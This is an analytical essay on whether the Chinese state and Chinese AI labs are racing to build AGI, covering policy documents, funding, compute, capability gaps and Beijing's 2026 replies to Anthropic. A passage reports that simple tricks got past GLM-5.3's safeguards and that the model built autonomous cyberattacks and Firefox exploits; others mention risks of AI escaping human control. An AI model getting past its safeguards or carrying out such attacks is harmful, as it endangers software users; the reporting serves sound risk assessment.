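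The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature approved in March 2026, encourages work on AI agents, robots and other technologies, then says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. But a 2017 policy document used the same phrase, so the claim is true only if the phrase meant something else then. Kendra Schaefer, who wrote the note, thinks "explore" suggests that Beijing doubts that today's methods are the only route to more general AI, or doesn't want to tie national strategy to a disputed idea. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* likewise finds the wording deliberately cautious, with no near-term timeline.

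Costigan adds that the phrase, though included in the five-year plan, is missing from the government's 2026 work report, which sets out the year's tasks. This suggests that the government considers general AI important but not urgent.

One LessWrong participant thought the plan's drafters hadn't grasped what AGI was, because the 140-page five-year plan gave it less than half a sentence. Another replied that even a short mention matters, because officials' promotions usually depend on what is in a five-year plan. Both may be right, since the mention lets an ambitious official spend money on AGI research but sets no target.

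Other parts of the plan are much more combative. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing in the DigiChina collection, counted 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the previous plan. The plan describes "fierce international competition" and uses military metaphors such as "storm heavily fortified positions". By contrast, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the party's science and technology commission, said around the start of 2025 that China "will not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". ChinaTalk's Believer dismisses Ding's remark as diplomacy meant to reassure Americans, and it is weak evidence by itself.

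In July 2025, Xi complained to his own officials that every province was proposing the same few projects: "artificial intelligence, computing power and new energy vehicles". He asked whether they all had to develop industries in those directions. A leader who thought that a few months' lead in AI would settle the world's future would be unlikely to list it beside electric cars as something local officials had overdone. The complaint doesn't show that Xi was indifferent to AI, though, because he may have wanted fewer, larger AI projects.

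### Running several other races

Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers' goal is "not to achieve AGI" but to use AI to improve a wide range of industries and services. He thinks China is running several other races:

- Efficiency. Chinese labs try to get more out of each chip, for example with models that use only part of themselves to answer a question.
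- Adoption. Many Chinese companies let anyone download their models for free, and downloads of Chinese models from the sharing site Hugging Face have overtaken those of American ones.
- Physical integration. Chinese firms are putting AI into cars, phones, delivery drones and robots, where they can draw on the country's existing factories and suppliers. The robot maker Unitree said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

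Chan also describes a fourth effort, to make China self-sufficient in semiconductors. He calls this one "Manhattan Project-like".

In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan gives two reasons for this pattern. Beijing encourages it, and Chinese companies lack the chips and money to copy the American approach. The second reason makes it harder to infer what China wants from what it does, because if shortages explain most of its choices, it might join an AGI race as soon as it had enough chips.

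Loke and Ó hÉigeartaigh put more weight on the government's own choices. In The Wire China, they describe AI as part of a larger attempt by Xi and the Politburo, set out in a 2024 resolution on reform, to move the economy away from cheap exports. Advisers who doubt that today's models will be enough to reach AGI also have less reason to favor putting all of China's resources for AI into making them bigger.

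An American Affairs article, however, suggests that China's central government hasn't settled on any one view of AI and is supporting a range of approaches. Some Chinese company founders believe in scaling up language models, as American labs do. Some researchers think AI has to learn by acting in the physical world. An influential third group treats AI as a general-purpose technology whose benefits go mainly to the people who apply it.

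### Where the money and chips go

The sums that China's government and state banks have announced are large, but they cover much more than AGI. ChinaTalk, American Affairs and Chan give these figures:

| Program | Amount |
|---|---|
| AI "megaproject" that followed the 2017 plan | about $300 million |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | $8.2 billion |
| Bank of China's support for AI | $140 billion over five years |
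| National venture capital fund, with robotics a key target | $138 billion |
| Planned 2026 spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | $650 billion |

ChinaTalk's Believer emphasizes the Bank of China program, announced in January 2025. Every major ministry and the big technology companies attended the launch. The bank's chairman called large AI models "a strategic pillar for ensuring national security" and named computing centers as a priority. The Skeptic replies that the money will also go to robotics, biomanufacturing, new materials and the "low-altitude economy" (drones and flying taxis). State banks also avoid risk, and betting on AGI is very risky. In any case, the four American companies planned to spend more than four times as much in 2026 as the bank promised over five years.

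Comparing Chinese state money with American private money is slightly unfair. The US government has no project to build AGI either, and leaves the work to companies. Chinese companies could likewise be racing without a state project, and some say openly that they want to build AGI.

The Chinese bureaucracy has had modest goals for the projects it has funded as general AI. After the Politburo's 2023 statement, the industry ministry made general AI a focus of a funding round, along with humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. The projects aimed to set up data centers with just 1,024 chips by 2025, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong also announced programs for general AI. The Believer points out that some went beyond language models to brain-inspired methods, but most of the applications were in areas like healthcare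 and city management.

The Believer thinks Chinese companies would build giant clusters if export controls didn't stop them. The Skeptic answers that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024 alone, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but scattered them among small data centers that often stood half idle. Guizhou, a province that specializes in data centers, has more than fifty. Together they have about as much AI computing power as 47,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to American Affairs, or a quarter of what xAI has at one site in Memphis.

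For computing power, Beijing's new five-year plan relies mainly on a national network that sends computing jobs to data centers with spare capacity. As Schaefer explains in the DigiChina collection, this helps China use the chips it already has. The network doesn't gather those chips in one place to train an enormous model. Paul Triolo notes in the same collection that the plan also calls for exploring "ultra-large" computing clusters, which would be much closer to what American labs do.

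Chan mentions that after Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing limited imports of them to protect China's own chip industry. This decision is better evidence of what Beijing wants than most of the speeches. A government that expected AGI to decide everything within two or three years would surely have taken as many chips as it could get. Beijing instead accepted slower progress now to depend less on America later, which suggests it expects a long competition.

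### The case from Wuhan

The fullest argument that the Chinese state does want AGI is *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It says that the United States and China are in a race to build AGI, a goal shared by Chinese companies, institutes "and the national government". William Hannas, formerly the CIA's senior expert on open sources about China, and his colleagues think that Americans have missed much of the race because they watch only large language models.

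In 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a platform for "autonomously controllable AGI" in Wuhan, an inland city with many computing centers. The platform was supposed to bring AI into the city's industry and research. The following year Peking University set up an institute there to build a "large-scale social simulator". Its chief scientist, Zhu Songchun, a former UCLA professor, believes AI can become truly general only by learning from an environment, much as a child does, with little data and many tasks.

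The simulator combines data about individuals, groups and public services in a three-dimensional model of a society with millions of people. Its developers want officials to use it to test policies, watch population movements and get early warning of trouble. They also want the AI to learn from the city it helps to govern and become more intelligent with use. They build values into the system from the start, partly to keep it in line with the Communist Party's priorities.

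Hannas and colleagues find support for this work in the national government. The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's main research funder, included such simulations in its 2025 guide to AGI research. In 2024, a vice minister of science spoke of reaching AGI by multiple paths. China often tests a technology in one city before spreading it to others, so Hannas and colleagues expect a national rollout if Wuhan succeeds.

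This seriously challenges the skeptics, who have mostly looked for signs of an American-style program. If Zhu is right, China could pursue AGI without 100,000-chip clusters by putting AI into factories and city offices, which the skeptics take as evidence that it isn't racing. The Jamestown Foundation similarly argues that Beijing is combining the spread of AI with the pursuit of AGI instead of choosing between them.

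Hannas and colleagues' claim about the national government's goal is stronger than their evidence for it. When they first make it, they cite DeepSeek's description of itself and their own earlier study of Chinese institutions doing AGI research. The research funder's guide is better evidence, but governments fund many lines of research that they aren't racing to finish. Most of what Hannas and colleagues report about the simulator comes from the people building it, who have strong reasons to promise a lot.

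Wuhan's computing power is also modest. The city expected to have 30 exaflops in 2025. Guizhou's 190 exaflops equal roughly 47,000 H100s, so Wuhan's 30 would equal about 7,400. The AI center that hosts the Institute of Automation's model had 0.4 exaflops in September 2024, or about 100 H100s. Chinese data centers don't all count exaflops the same way, so these figures could be several times too low, but even then they would be small next to the Memphis site. Zhu would say that his approach doesn't need so many chips. In that case it has to be judged by what it produces. The study describes a tool for managing cities that its builders hope will become something more.

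Treating every use of AI as a step toward AGI also makes it hard to test the claim that China is racing to build AGI. If building a giant cluster and installing AI in a steel mill both count as evidence for the claim, it is hard to think of anything China could do that would count against it.

### What a secret program would look like

China's government could be running an AGI program that it hasn't announced. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons program for years, and a Chinese leader who expected AGI to bring lasting dominance would have a good reason to keep an AGI program secret while America was ahead.

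A large program would be hard to hide, though. It would need tens of thousands of advanced chips, and Chinese companies don't have enough of them, so they would notice the loss. It would also need a lot of power. The local utility built five substations and 130 dedicated transmission lines to supply one data center zone in Guizhou, and the trade press reported on the construction. Well-known researchers would probably leave their jobs or stop publishing. ChinaTalk suggests watching for the government or major investors suddenly centralizing resources while changing their public tone.

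China's chip program gives some idea of how visible a crash effort would be. Parts of it are hard to see from outside, such as the Shenzhen laboratory that, Reuters reported in December 2025, had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine. These machines are used to make the most advanced chips, and China isn't allowed to buy them. But the program as a whole is easy to see. The government funds it openly, Huawei coordinates many of the suppliers, and the five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to reduce dependence on foreign technology. Xi also has a precedent in the Cold War effort that gave China nuclear weapons and a satellite. ChinaTalk notes that he talks about that kind of mobilization in the abstract but hadn't applied it to AGI.

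A small program could stay hidden much more easily. A team could use a few thousand chips inside an ordinary Huawei or Alibaba data center, and outsiders would have trouble telling its work from anyone else's. Beijing could also leave the research to companies, with no state program for outsiders to find, and take control later if one of them got close to AGI.

Hannas and colleagues complain that the United States has no reliable way to track Chinese AI, so everyone should be more open to the possibility that some of it is hidden. Yet they learned about the projects in Wuhan largely from Chinese newspapers, official websites and an online map. Foreigners had overlooked these projects even though the backers had been advertising them.

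### Since self-improving AI became a public issue

Most of this evidence is older than the public argument about recursive self-improvement, which became hard to ignore after Anthropic's research in June 2026 and Amodei's essay in September. In June, Chow reported in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (2026) that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with Anthropic. In September, researchers from leading Chinese universities and companies published a five-stage path to AI that improves itself without human help, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026). Their research paper did not commit the government to anything.

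The first official reaction was cool. On September 13, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay that put threats to social stability, such as deepfakes and foreign influence operations, first and cyberattacks second. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) points out that Chen didn't mention human extinction. But the next day, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Chinese officials had been preparing for some of the same risks that worried Anthropic's researchers, including loss of control.

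The tone changed on November 16, when the party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" is again ambiguous, and some readers take it to mean a looser "intelligence burst". The journal may also have been expressing its own view rather than official policy, and it didn't call for slowing down. Three days after the warning, Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", but the Chinese record of the meeting gives little detail.

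ChinaTalk's Believer argued in 2025 that people who worry about AGI must believe it is possible. By that reasoning, the Qiushi article is evidence that the idea of superintelligence has reached the top of the party. It doesn't show what the party will do. Leaders who think AI might escape control have reason to want limits, but also to want the most powerful AI in their own hands. Aschenbrenner predicted that Beijing would race once it took AGI seriously, and this could be the beginning of that shift. So far, the change is in what officials and party journals say. A change in spending or organization would be much stronger evidence.

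### How sure one can be

It is close to certain that the Chinese government wants to lead the world in AI and is competing hard to do so. It states this goal in its plans, and few other governments can match its spending on chips, robots and data centers. It also wants AI for its military and security agencies, so Anthropic's warnings about surveillance and drones don't depend on whether China is racing to AGI.

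Up to the summer of 2026, the Chinese government very likely (perhaps 90%) had no central program to build AGI on the scale of even one large American lab. The wording of its plans, the scattered chips, the small grants and the limits on Nvidia imports all support this conclusion. ChinaTalk judged in early 2025 that the Skeptic had the stronger case, and later evidence hasn't reversed that judgment. The Chinese AGI Manhattan Project that Altman reportedly described in 2017 almost certainly didn't exist, and Helberg had no good grounds for telling Reuters in 2024 that China was racing toward AGI.

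It is much less clear what Xi privately believes about superintelligence. China's leaders could have produced nearly the same documents whether they thought it was decades away or thought it was near but preferred to let companies take the risks. The Qiushi article makes the second possibility somewhat more plausible than it was a year earlier.

Chinese policy can change quickly, which makes the future even harder to judge. Schaefer was struck that the five-year plan already included AI agents, which had become popular only a few months before. The skeptics will need to reconsider if the government's next work report, due in March 2027, sets a goal for general AI, or if a central agency starts gathering chips into one of the ultra-large clusters that the plan mentions.

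## What Chinese AI companies are trying to build

China could be in a race to AGI even without a government program, because several of its leading companies say they want to build it. ChinaTalk collected statements their leaders had made by early 2025. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, wanted to plan for AGI "based on large models" and to "lead the world". Yan Junjie of MiniMax compared the road to AGI to the Long March, the 1930s Communist retreat that the party remembers as the start of its rise to power.

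Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, called AGI the company's "ultimate goal" and described it as AI that could do more than 80% of what people can do, a much stronger idea than general-purpose AI. Wu reasoned that AGI would create the world's largest industry because wages make up half of the world's GDP. At Alibaba's cloud computing conference in September 2025, Wu went further, presenting AGI as a step toward self-improving superintelligence.

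Founders have reasons to say they aim to build AGI whether or not they expect to succeed, because the prospect attracts researchers and investors in Beijing as it does in San Francisco. But their statements are much clearer than the half-sentence on general AI in China's five-year plan.

These statements also differ from what American executives say. Wu wanted AGI because it would make a lot of money. None of the statements mentions defeating the United States, though Tang's wish to lead the world comes close. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, told Transformer that Americans treat AGI as a heroic story in which one lab reaches a frontier and begins a new era for humanity. He doesn't see that "epic, messianic narrative" in most Chinese discussion. Wu's September speech may be an exception.

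Many people in Chinese AI have other aims. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu now at Tsinghua University, thinks most Chinese companies are working on applications. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, has said that nobody knows how to reach AGI yet. The startup 01.AI has backed away from building large general models of its own. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, and Zhu Songchun, the scientist behind Wuhan's social simulator, both think larger language models would not be enough because AGI will have to act in the physical world.

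These doubts do little to rule out a race, because a race needs only a few competitors near the front. In late 2026, Moonshot and Zhipu had the best-scoring open-weight models (models anyone can download), and the founders of both companies want AGI. If Zhu is right about language models, Moonshot and Zhipu are making the same mistake as OpenAI and Anthropic, but they are still competing with those companies.

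The government has given these companies recognition without adopting their goal. Within weeks of R1's success, Liang met Premier Li Qiang and then Xi, although hardware makers such as Huawei and BYD got the best seats at the meeting with Xi. Liang and Li reportedly discussed the government's 2025 work report. ChinaTalk's Skeptic notes that the report promised wider use of large models and AI-enabled phones, and concludes that if Liang had asked for a push toward AGI, he "came out empty-handed". Regulators have also slowed companies down. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot in March 2023 but waited months for permission to release it to the public.

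### Money and chips

Chinese companies have much less money and computing power to pursue AGI. The figures below come from Brookings, Transformer and two publications by the research group Epoch AI: *The Epoch Brief* of November 11 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) and *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026).

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
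| Capital spending | Alibaba: $53 billion over three years | Microsoft: about $80 billion in 2025 alone |
| Money for a leading startup | Zhipu: about $2 billion in total, including its stock market listing | OpenAI: $13 billion from Microsoft alone |
| Share of the world's AI compute delivered since 2022 | about 10% | 72% |
| One of the largest data centers | Huawei, Horinger: equal to 81,000 H100 chips | SpaceX, Colossus 2: about 14 times as much |

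Alibaba plans to spend an average of nearly $18 billion a year over three years. The four American companies that planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 average about nine times as much each. Even so, Alibaba's plan exceeds its total capital spending between 2015 and 2024, and in September 2025 Wu said the company would spend more than it first announced.

The startups have had a harder time raising money. According to ChinaTalk, investors in early 2025 valued OpenAI at $300 billion and Anthropic at $61.5 billion, while no major Chinese AI startup with outside investors was valued at more than $3.3 billion. Zhipu and Anthropic have both listed their shares since, so these valuations are out of date. Liang complained that investors wanted quick returns and hesitated to back real innovation. DeepSeek had no outside investors at that time and was funded by its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer.

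Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries, which Epoch AI's count of compute by location would miss. But Dan Wang gives a similar estimate in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), putting American computing capacity at roughly seven times China's. Huawei probably can't fill the gap soon. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, think export controls make it unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030.

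Cottier and Bye used satellite photographs to estimate the size of Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on and around the buildings, then worked out how much power the buildings could use and how many chips that power could run. Their estimate was about 113,000 Huawei chips, equal to 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. In early 2025 ChinaTalk's Skeptic said that nobody in China was building clusters of 100,000 chips. Huawei has since put roughly that many on one campus, although they probably serve many different customers. By the time it had, the largest American site had the equivalent of more than a million H100s.

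Shortages limit what Chinese labs can do, so their modest spending doesn't show that they care less about AGI than American labs do. Alibaba's rising budget suggests that at least the richest of them would spend more if they could.

### Three months behind, or nine

The most precise recent estimate of the gap comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses an index designed to compare models over time. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first day when a publicly available closed model (one that its maker does not let people download) had an equal or higher score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

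A gap measured this way grows even when nobody releases anything. Kimi was 64 days behind on November 4, when Moonshot published its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and it fell another day behind every day after that. The measure also leaves out unreleased models, as Raschka acknowledges, so the real American lead may be longer than the measured one.

Epoch AI gets a similar result with its own index, which combines many tests. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average. The difference in scores was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

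The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of the Epoch index that covers only cybersecurity. The best open-weight model on that index is Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of October 23, report its score as 160, between GPT-5.4 in March (157) and GPT-5.5 in April (162). By October the best closed models had reached 171. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests, so a difference of two or three points may mean little.

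Open-weight models also look better on tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train on problems like those in a public test, on purpose or by accident. Wang puts the overall American lead at six to nine months, which is plausible if the private tests are the better guide. A three-month estimate of the lead is probably too low for work unlike anything in the tests.

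Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Zhipu's model can build complete cyberattacks without human help, as Mythos Preview could when Anthropic announced it five months earlier. In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past the Zhipu model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but Epoch AI's researchers also found the model dangerous. In an offline experiment that Bogaart and colleagues describe, it broke into six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users.

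This supports Anthropic's claim that a short lead can be useful. During those five months, Anthropic's partners with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software, which let them start repairs before attackers could get a similar model.

But Zhipu then let everyone download GLM-5.3, including American companies that wanted to test their own defenses. That would be an odd choice if the model were meant to help win lasting dominance. A report by House committee chairmen, published in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), offers another explanation, that giving models away is a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state money, to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Even if the report is right, trying to win users this way is very different from racing to a monopoly on superintelligence. The companies could still stop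 publishing their best models if they came to expect such a monopoly.

### Pressure without a state program

These companies can put pressure on American labs by taking their customers, even if the Chinese government has no interest in AGI and the companies never build it. The House report found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. According to Brookings, Airbnb's chief executive has said that the company's customer service system relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called "fast and cheap".

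The companies' defenders are right that this rivalry doesn't depend on a secret program in Beijing, but the rivalry doesn't justify everything American companies have said about the race. Fear of losing Airbnb's business is a reason to cut prices or release models sooner. It is a much weaker reason to accept a greater risk of disaster, which would make sense only if the alternative were something like military domination. As Wang argues, an American lab would also have trouble keeping a monopoly on superintelligence with capable rivals only months behind.

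### Does American speed set Chinese speed?

Chinese labs are closer to American ones than their supply of chips would suggest. If the cost of training a model of a given ability falls fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, a lab with a seventh as much compute would need about 17 months to match a model through greater efficiency alone. If its compute also grew two and a half times a year, it would need only about ten. The calculation is crude because a country's total compute says little about how much one lab uses to train one model. But most estimates of the gap are shorter than ten months, so Chinese labs seem to have other help or to be unusually efficient.

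Parekh (2026), in the November newsletter post *AI*, writes that Chinese companies had three kinds of help from the United States: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centers just outside China, and the outputs of American models, which they used to train their own. The House report similarly concludes that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models.

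Others think this gives Chinese engineers too little credit. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes a letter in which technology companies, later joined by OpenAI, rejected the charge that Moonshot had based Kimi on stolen material. The companies called distillation a technique that every major lab uses. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks distillation is probably only part of the explanation, since Chinese labs have published real innovations that American AI leaders recognize. DeepSeek's V3.2, for example, uses a more efficient way of relating parts of a text to one another, and nearly matched GPT-5 on difficult reasoning, probably with far less compute.

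American labs also help Chinese ones by showing what works. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025. OpenAI had released o1-preview, the first well-known model that reasoned at length before answering, exactly 130 days earlier, on September 12, 2024. DeepSeek still had to work out how to train such a model, but it knew the effort was likely to succeed.

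If Chinese labs depend on American work this much, their speed depends partly on American speed. The launch record is consistent with that. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the leader at launch and its successor was 64 days behind, even though Bogaart and colleagues report that the best models have been improving faster since late 2024. Chinese labs might also have kept up through their own research and larger budgets, so the dates alone can't settle the question.

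Parekh writes that in November 2026 Washington and the American labs moved to block all three kinds of help at once, which may provide a better test. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap could grow to as much as nine months. If it does, that will be good evidence that Chinese labs depended on American chips and models, but it will be hard to tell which mattered more.

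The argument that China will build AGI anyway is incomplete without a date. If American labs slowed down, Moonshot and DeepSeek could still reach the current frontier within months. Their pace after that is much less certain, because neither has yet had to advance the frontier without another lab ahead of it.

### Where the goal came from

If Chinese founders adopted the goal of AGI from American labs, those labs helped create the competitors they now warn about. The dates partly support this idea. Moonshot and DeepSeek started in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release. But Zhipu was founded in 2019 and MiniMax in 2021, the same year the Institute of Automation announced its AGI platform in Wuhan. Some Chinese researchers already wanted to build AGI before OpenAI made it a popular goal, and Zhu was pursuing it by a different method.

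The founders also use language similar to OpenAI's. Tang has talked about research on "superintelligence and superalignment". OpenAI made "superalignment" well known in 2023 as a name for the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. Wu describes AGI in terms of how much human work it could do, which resembles the definition in OpenAI's 2018 charter. Shared vocabulary is weak evidence about motives, though, because researchers everywhere read the same papers.

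In a 2024 interview with a Chinese business publication, Liang said that the real gap between China and the United States was between originality and imitation, and that China could not remain a follower forever. He implicitly acknowledged that Americans had set the direction, but gave this as a reason for Chinese companies to do original work.

The success of DeepSeek's R1 model swayed at least one prominent skeptic of AGI. Allen Zhu Xiaohu, a venture capitalist, had dismissed believers in AGI as "delusional", but in February 2025 he said that "DeepSeek is almost making me believe in AGI." He was reacting to a Chinese model that worked, rather than to anything Altman or Aschenbrenner had said about China.

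In the statements ChinaTalk quotes, no founder gives American warnings about China as a reason for building AGI. The blog post by the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu comes closest. Liu was worried about Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI, and might have been just as worried if Amodei had never mentioned China.

OpenAI probably encouraged some Chinese AI companies, but more by its success than by its warnings about China. Moonshot and DeepSeek would almost certainly still exist if OpenAI had released ChatGPT and kept promising AGI without ever talking about a race. Their adoption of OpenAI's goal is therefore poor evidence that talk of a race helps create one. It better supports Hyams's argument that American labs speed up Chinese ones by building stronger models.

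## How Chinese officials and companies have answered American statements

By 2026, American talk of a race was clearly reaching Beijing. Chinese ministries, state newspapers and scientists were replying to American labs, sometimes within two days, and quoting the labs' leaders. Most treated the labs' warnings as a sales pitch or a plan to hold China back, and hardly any treated them as news that a contest for lasting dominance had begun.

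### Before the September essay

An early official reply came in September 2025, after Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies from using its services on the grounds that they might end up helping hostile armies and intelligence agencies. China's Foreign Ministry said the same day that it opposed turning technology and trade into political tools or weapons, and that doing so helped nobody. The Chinese edition of Global Times, a nationalist tabloid that belongs to the party's People's Daily group, dismissed the ban in a headline as "commercial hype". But an Anthropic executive had said the ban would cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, which suggests it was more than publicity.

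Later replies were more detailed. Anthropic published its policy paper about competition with China in May 2026, and 16 days later Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry, answered with *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (Liang and Hu, 2026). Liang and Hu called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed", presumably because American and Chinese leaders were meeting in Beijing that month. They accurately described the 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic hoped for, and complained that the company had advised Washington to slow China down instead of calling for dialogue.

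In June, scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai summarized Anthropic's research on recursive self-improvement without such hostility. They relayed its warning that AI might improve too fast for governments to respond, and repeated the company's figure that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic as of May, with the caution that lines of code are not the same as productivity.

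On August 30, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account connected to the state broadcaster CCTV, published a much angrier post. Yuyuan Tantian (2026) began with Amodei's hopes for AI, including cures for most diseases and a doubling of human lifespans, then asked how a company so sure that it was saving humanity had become synonymous with "overreach, surveillance, and hegemony". The account had followed Anthropic closely enough to cite the share of the world's developers using Claude Code (39%) and the $30 trillion market that the company reportedly planned to describe to investors. It also repeated a warning from China's industry ministry that Claude Code could send users' location and identity to remote servers without their consent.

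The account often signals official thinking, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The post made substantive talks on AI conditional on the United States proving that its companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. It also called on all participants to work out together which dangers were real security threats and which were "mere technological competition". Xi and Trump were due to meet on September 24, so the post was partly an opening position in a negotiation.

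Anthropic drew most of these replies, although OpenAI had talked of a race just as freely. The most likely reason is that Anthropic had shut out Chinese customers, accused Chinese labs of copying and lobbied for tighter chip controls. Chinese officials seem to pay more attention to what a company does, or asks Washington to do, than to how it describes the race.

### September 8 to 14, 2026

On Tuesday, September 8, in the week of Amodei's essay, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory on a separate matter, accusing Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

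Two Chinese ministries replied on September 9, 2026. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, told the United States to stop making false allegations but said the two countries "should step up cooperation" on AI, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson was harsher, calling the advisory evidence that Washington was pursuing "technological hegemony and a monopoly on computing power". The ministry offered talks but promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies.

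Some later coverage mistook this statement for a reply to Amodei. The ministry issued the statement, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), three days before his essay came out. It answered a question about the advisory and did not mention Amodei. *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, gives the same date and target. Yet Stan wrote on September 14 that the ministry had called Amodei's essay further proof of American technological hegemony. Stan's source was a Global Times article that had correctly dated the statement to a few days before the essay.

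The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures in response to an accusation by the US government, not a chief executive's essay. The mistake matters because the ministry can act on such threats, and making one over an essay would be strong evidence that lab leaders' words alone can provoke Beijing. The ministry had also responded to the US government on July 27, when American officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's Kimi K3. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the July statement, calls it the Chinese government's first direct response to the charge that Moonshot had distilled American models.

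China's Ministry of Commerce did mention the labs in its September statement, but as businesses. It accused Washington of tying "the interests of certain companies and capital to national security" and said some American AI companies were abusing their position by putting broad geographic restrictions in their user agreements. The ministry named no companies, but Anthropic's 2025 ban fits the description.

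Amodei published his essay on Saturday, September 12, asking the industry to slow down and Washington to keep chips from China. He hoped the measures against China would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

On Sunday Global Times published an editorial calling Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, "packed with containment provisions targeting China" (quoted in ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). The newspaper's reporters counted 12 mentions of China in the essay and interviewed experts for *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said the essay contradicted itself because Amodei admitted that slowing AI worldwide would need China's cooperation while proposing restrictions meant to slow China down. The minister of state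 security's essay on AI risks appeared the same day, so Chinese officials were not treating the dangers themselves as an American invention.

*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* includes a Reuters reporter's question about the calls by Amodei, Altman and Musk to slow down, and about Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage would endanger the United States. Guo replied in three sentences, saying that AI was important for the wellbeing of all humanity and that everyone should promote its "open and inclusive development". Guo also warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI and serve nobody's interest. Guo did not name Amodei, mention chips or say whether China would consider slowing down.

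It is unclear which fears Guo meant, because the reporter's question had combined fear of AI with fear of China. On Monday night Global Times presented the remark as criticism of Amodei's claims about China, and on Wednesday as a response to the "slow down" narrative. The first interpretation is more plausible, since China's minister of state security had just been warning about AI himself.

A spokesperson's answer is weak evidence that officials care about a subject, because reporters choose the questions. At the same briefing, Guo also took questions about Yemen, Iran and Indonesian industrial policy. The August post and the Global Times editorial are better evidence that people in Beijing follow the labs, because neither was prompted by a question.

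Guo's tone was also much milder than the Commerce Ministry's five days earlier. This partly reflects a difference between the ministries, since Mao Ning had also been fairly mild about the advisory. But the Commerce Ministry, which has power over trade, seems not to have responded to Amodei's essay. This fits the idea that Beijing saves its threats for US government actions.

### One interpretation for two American positions

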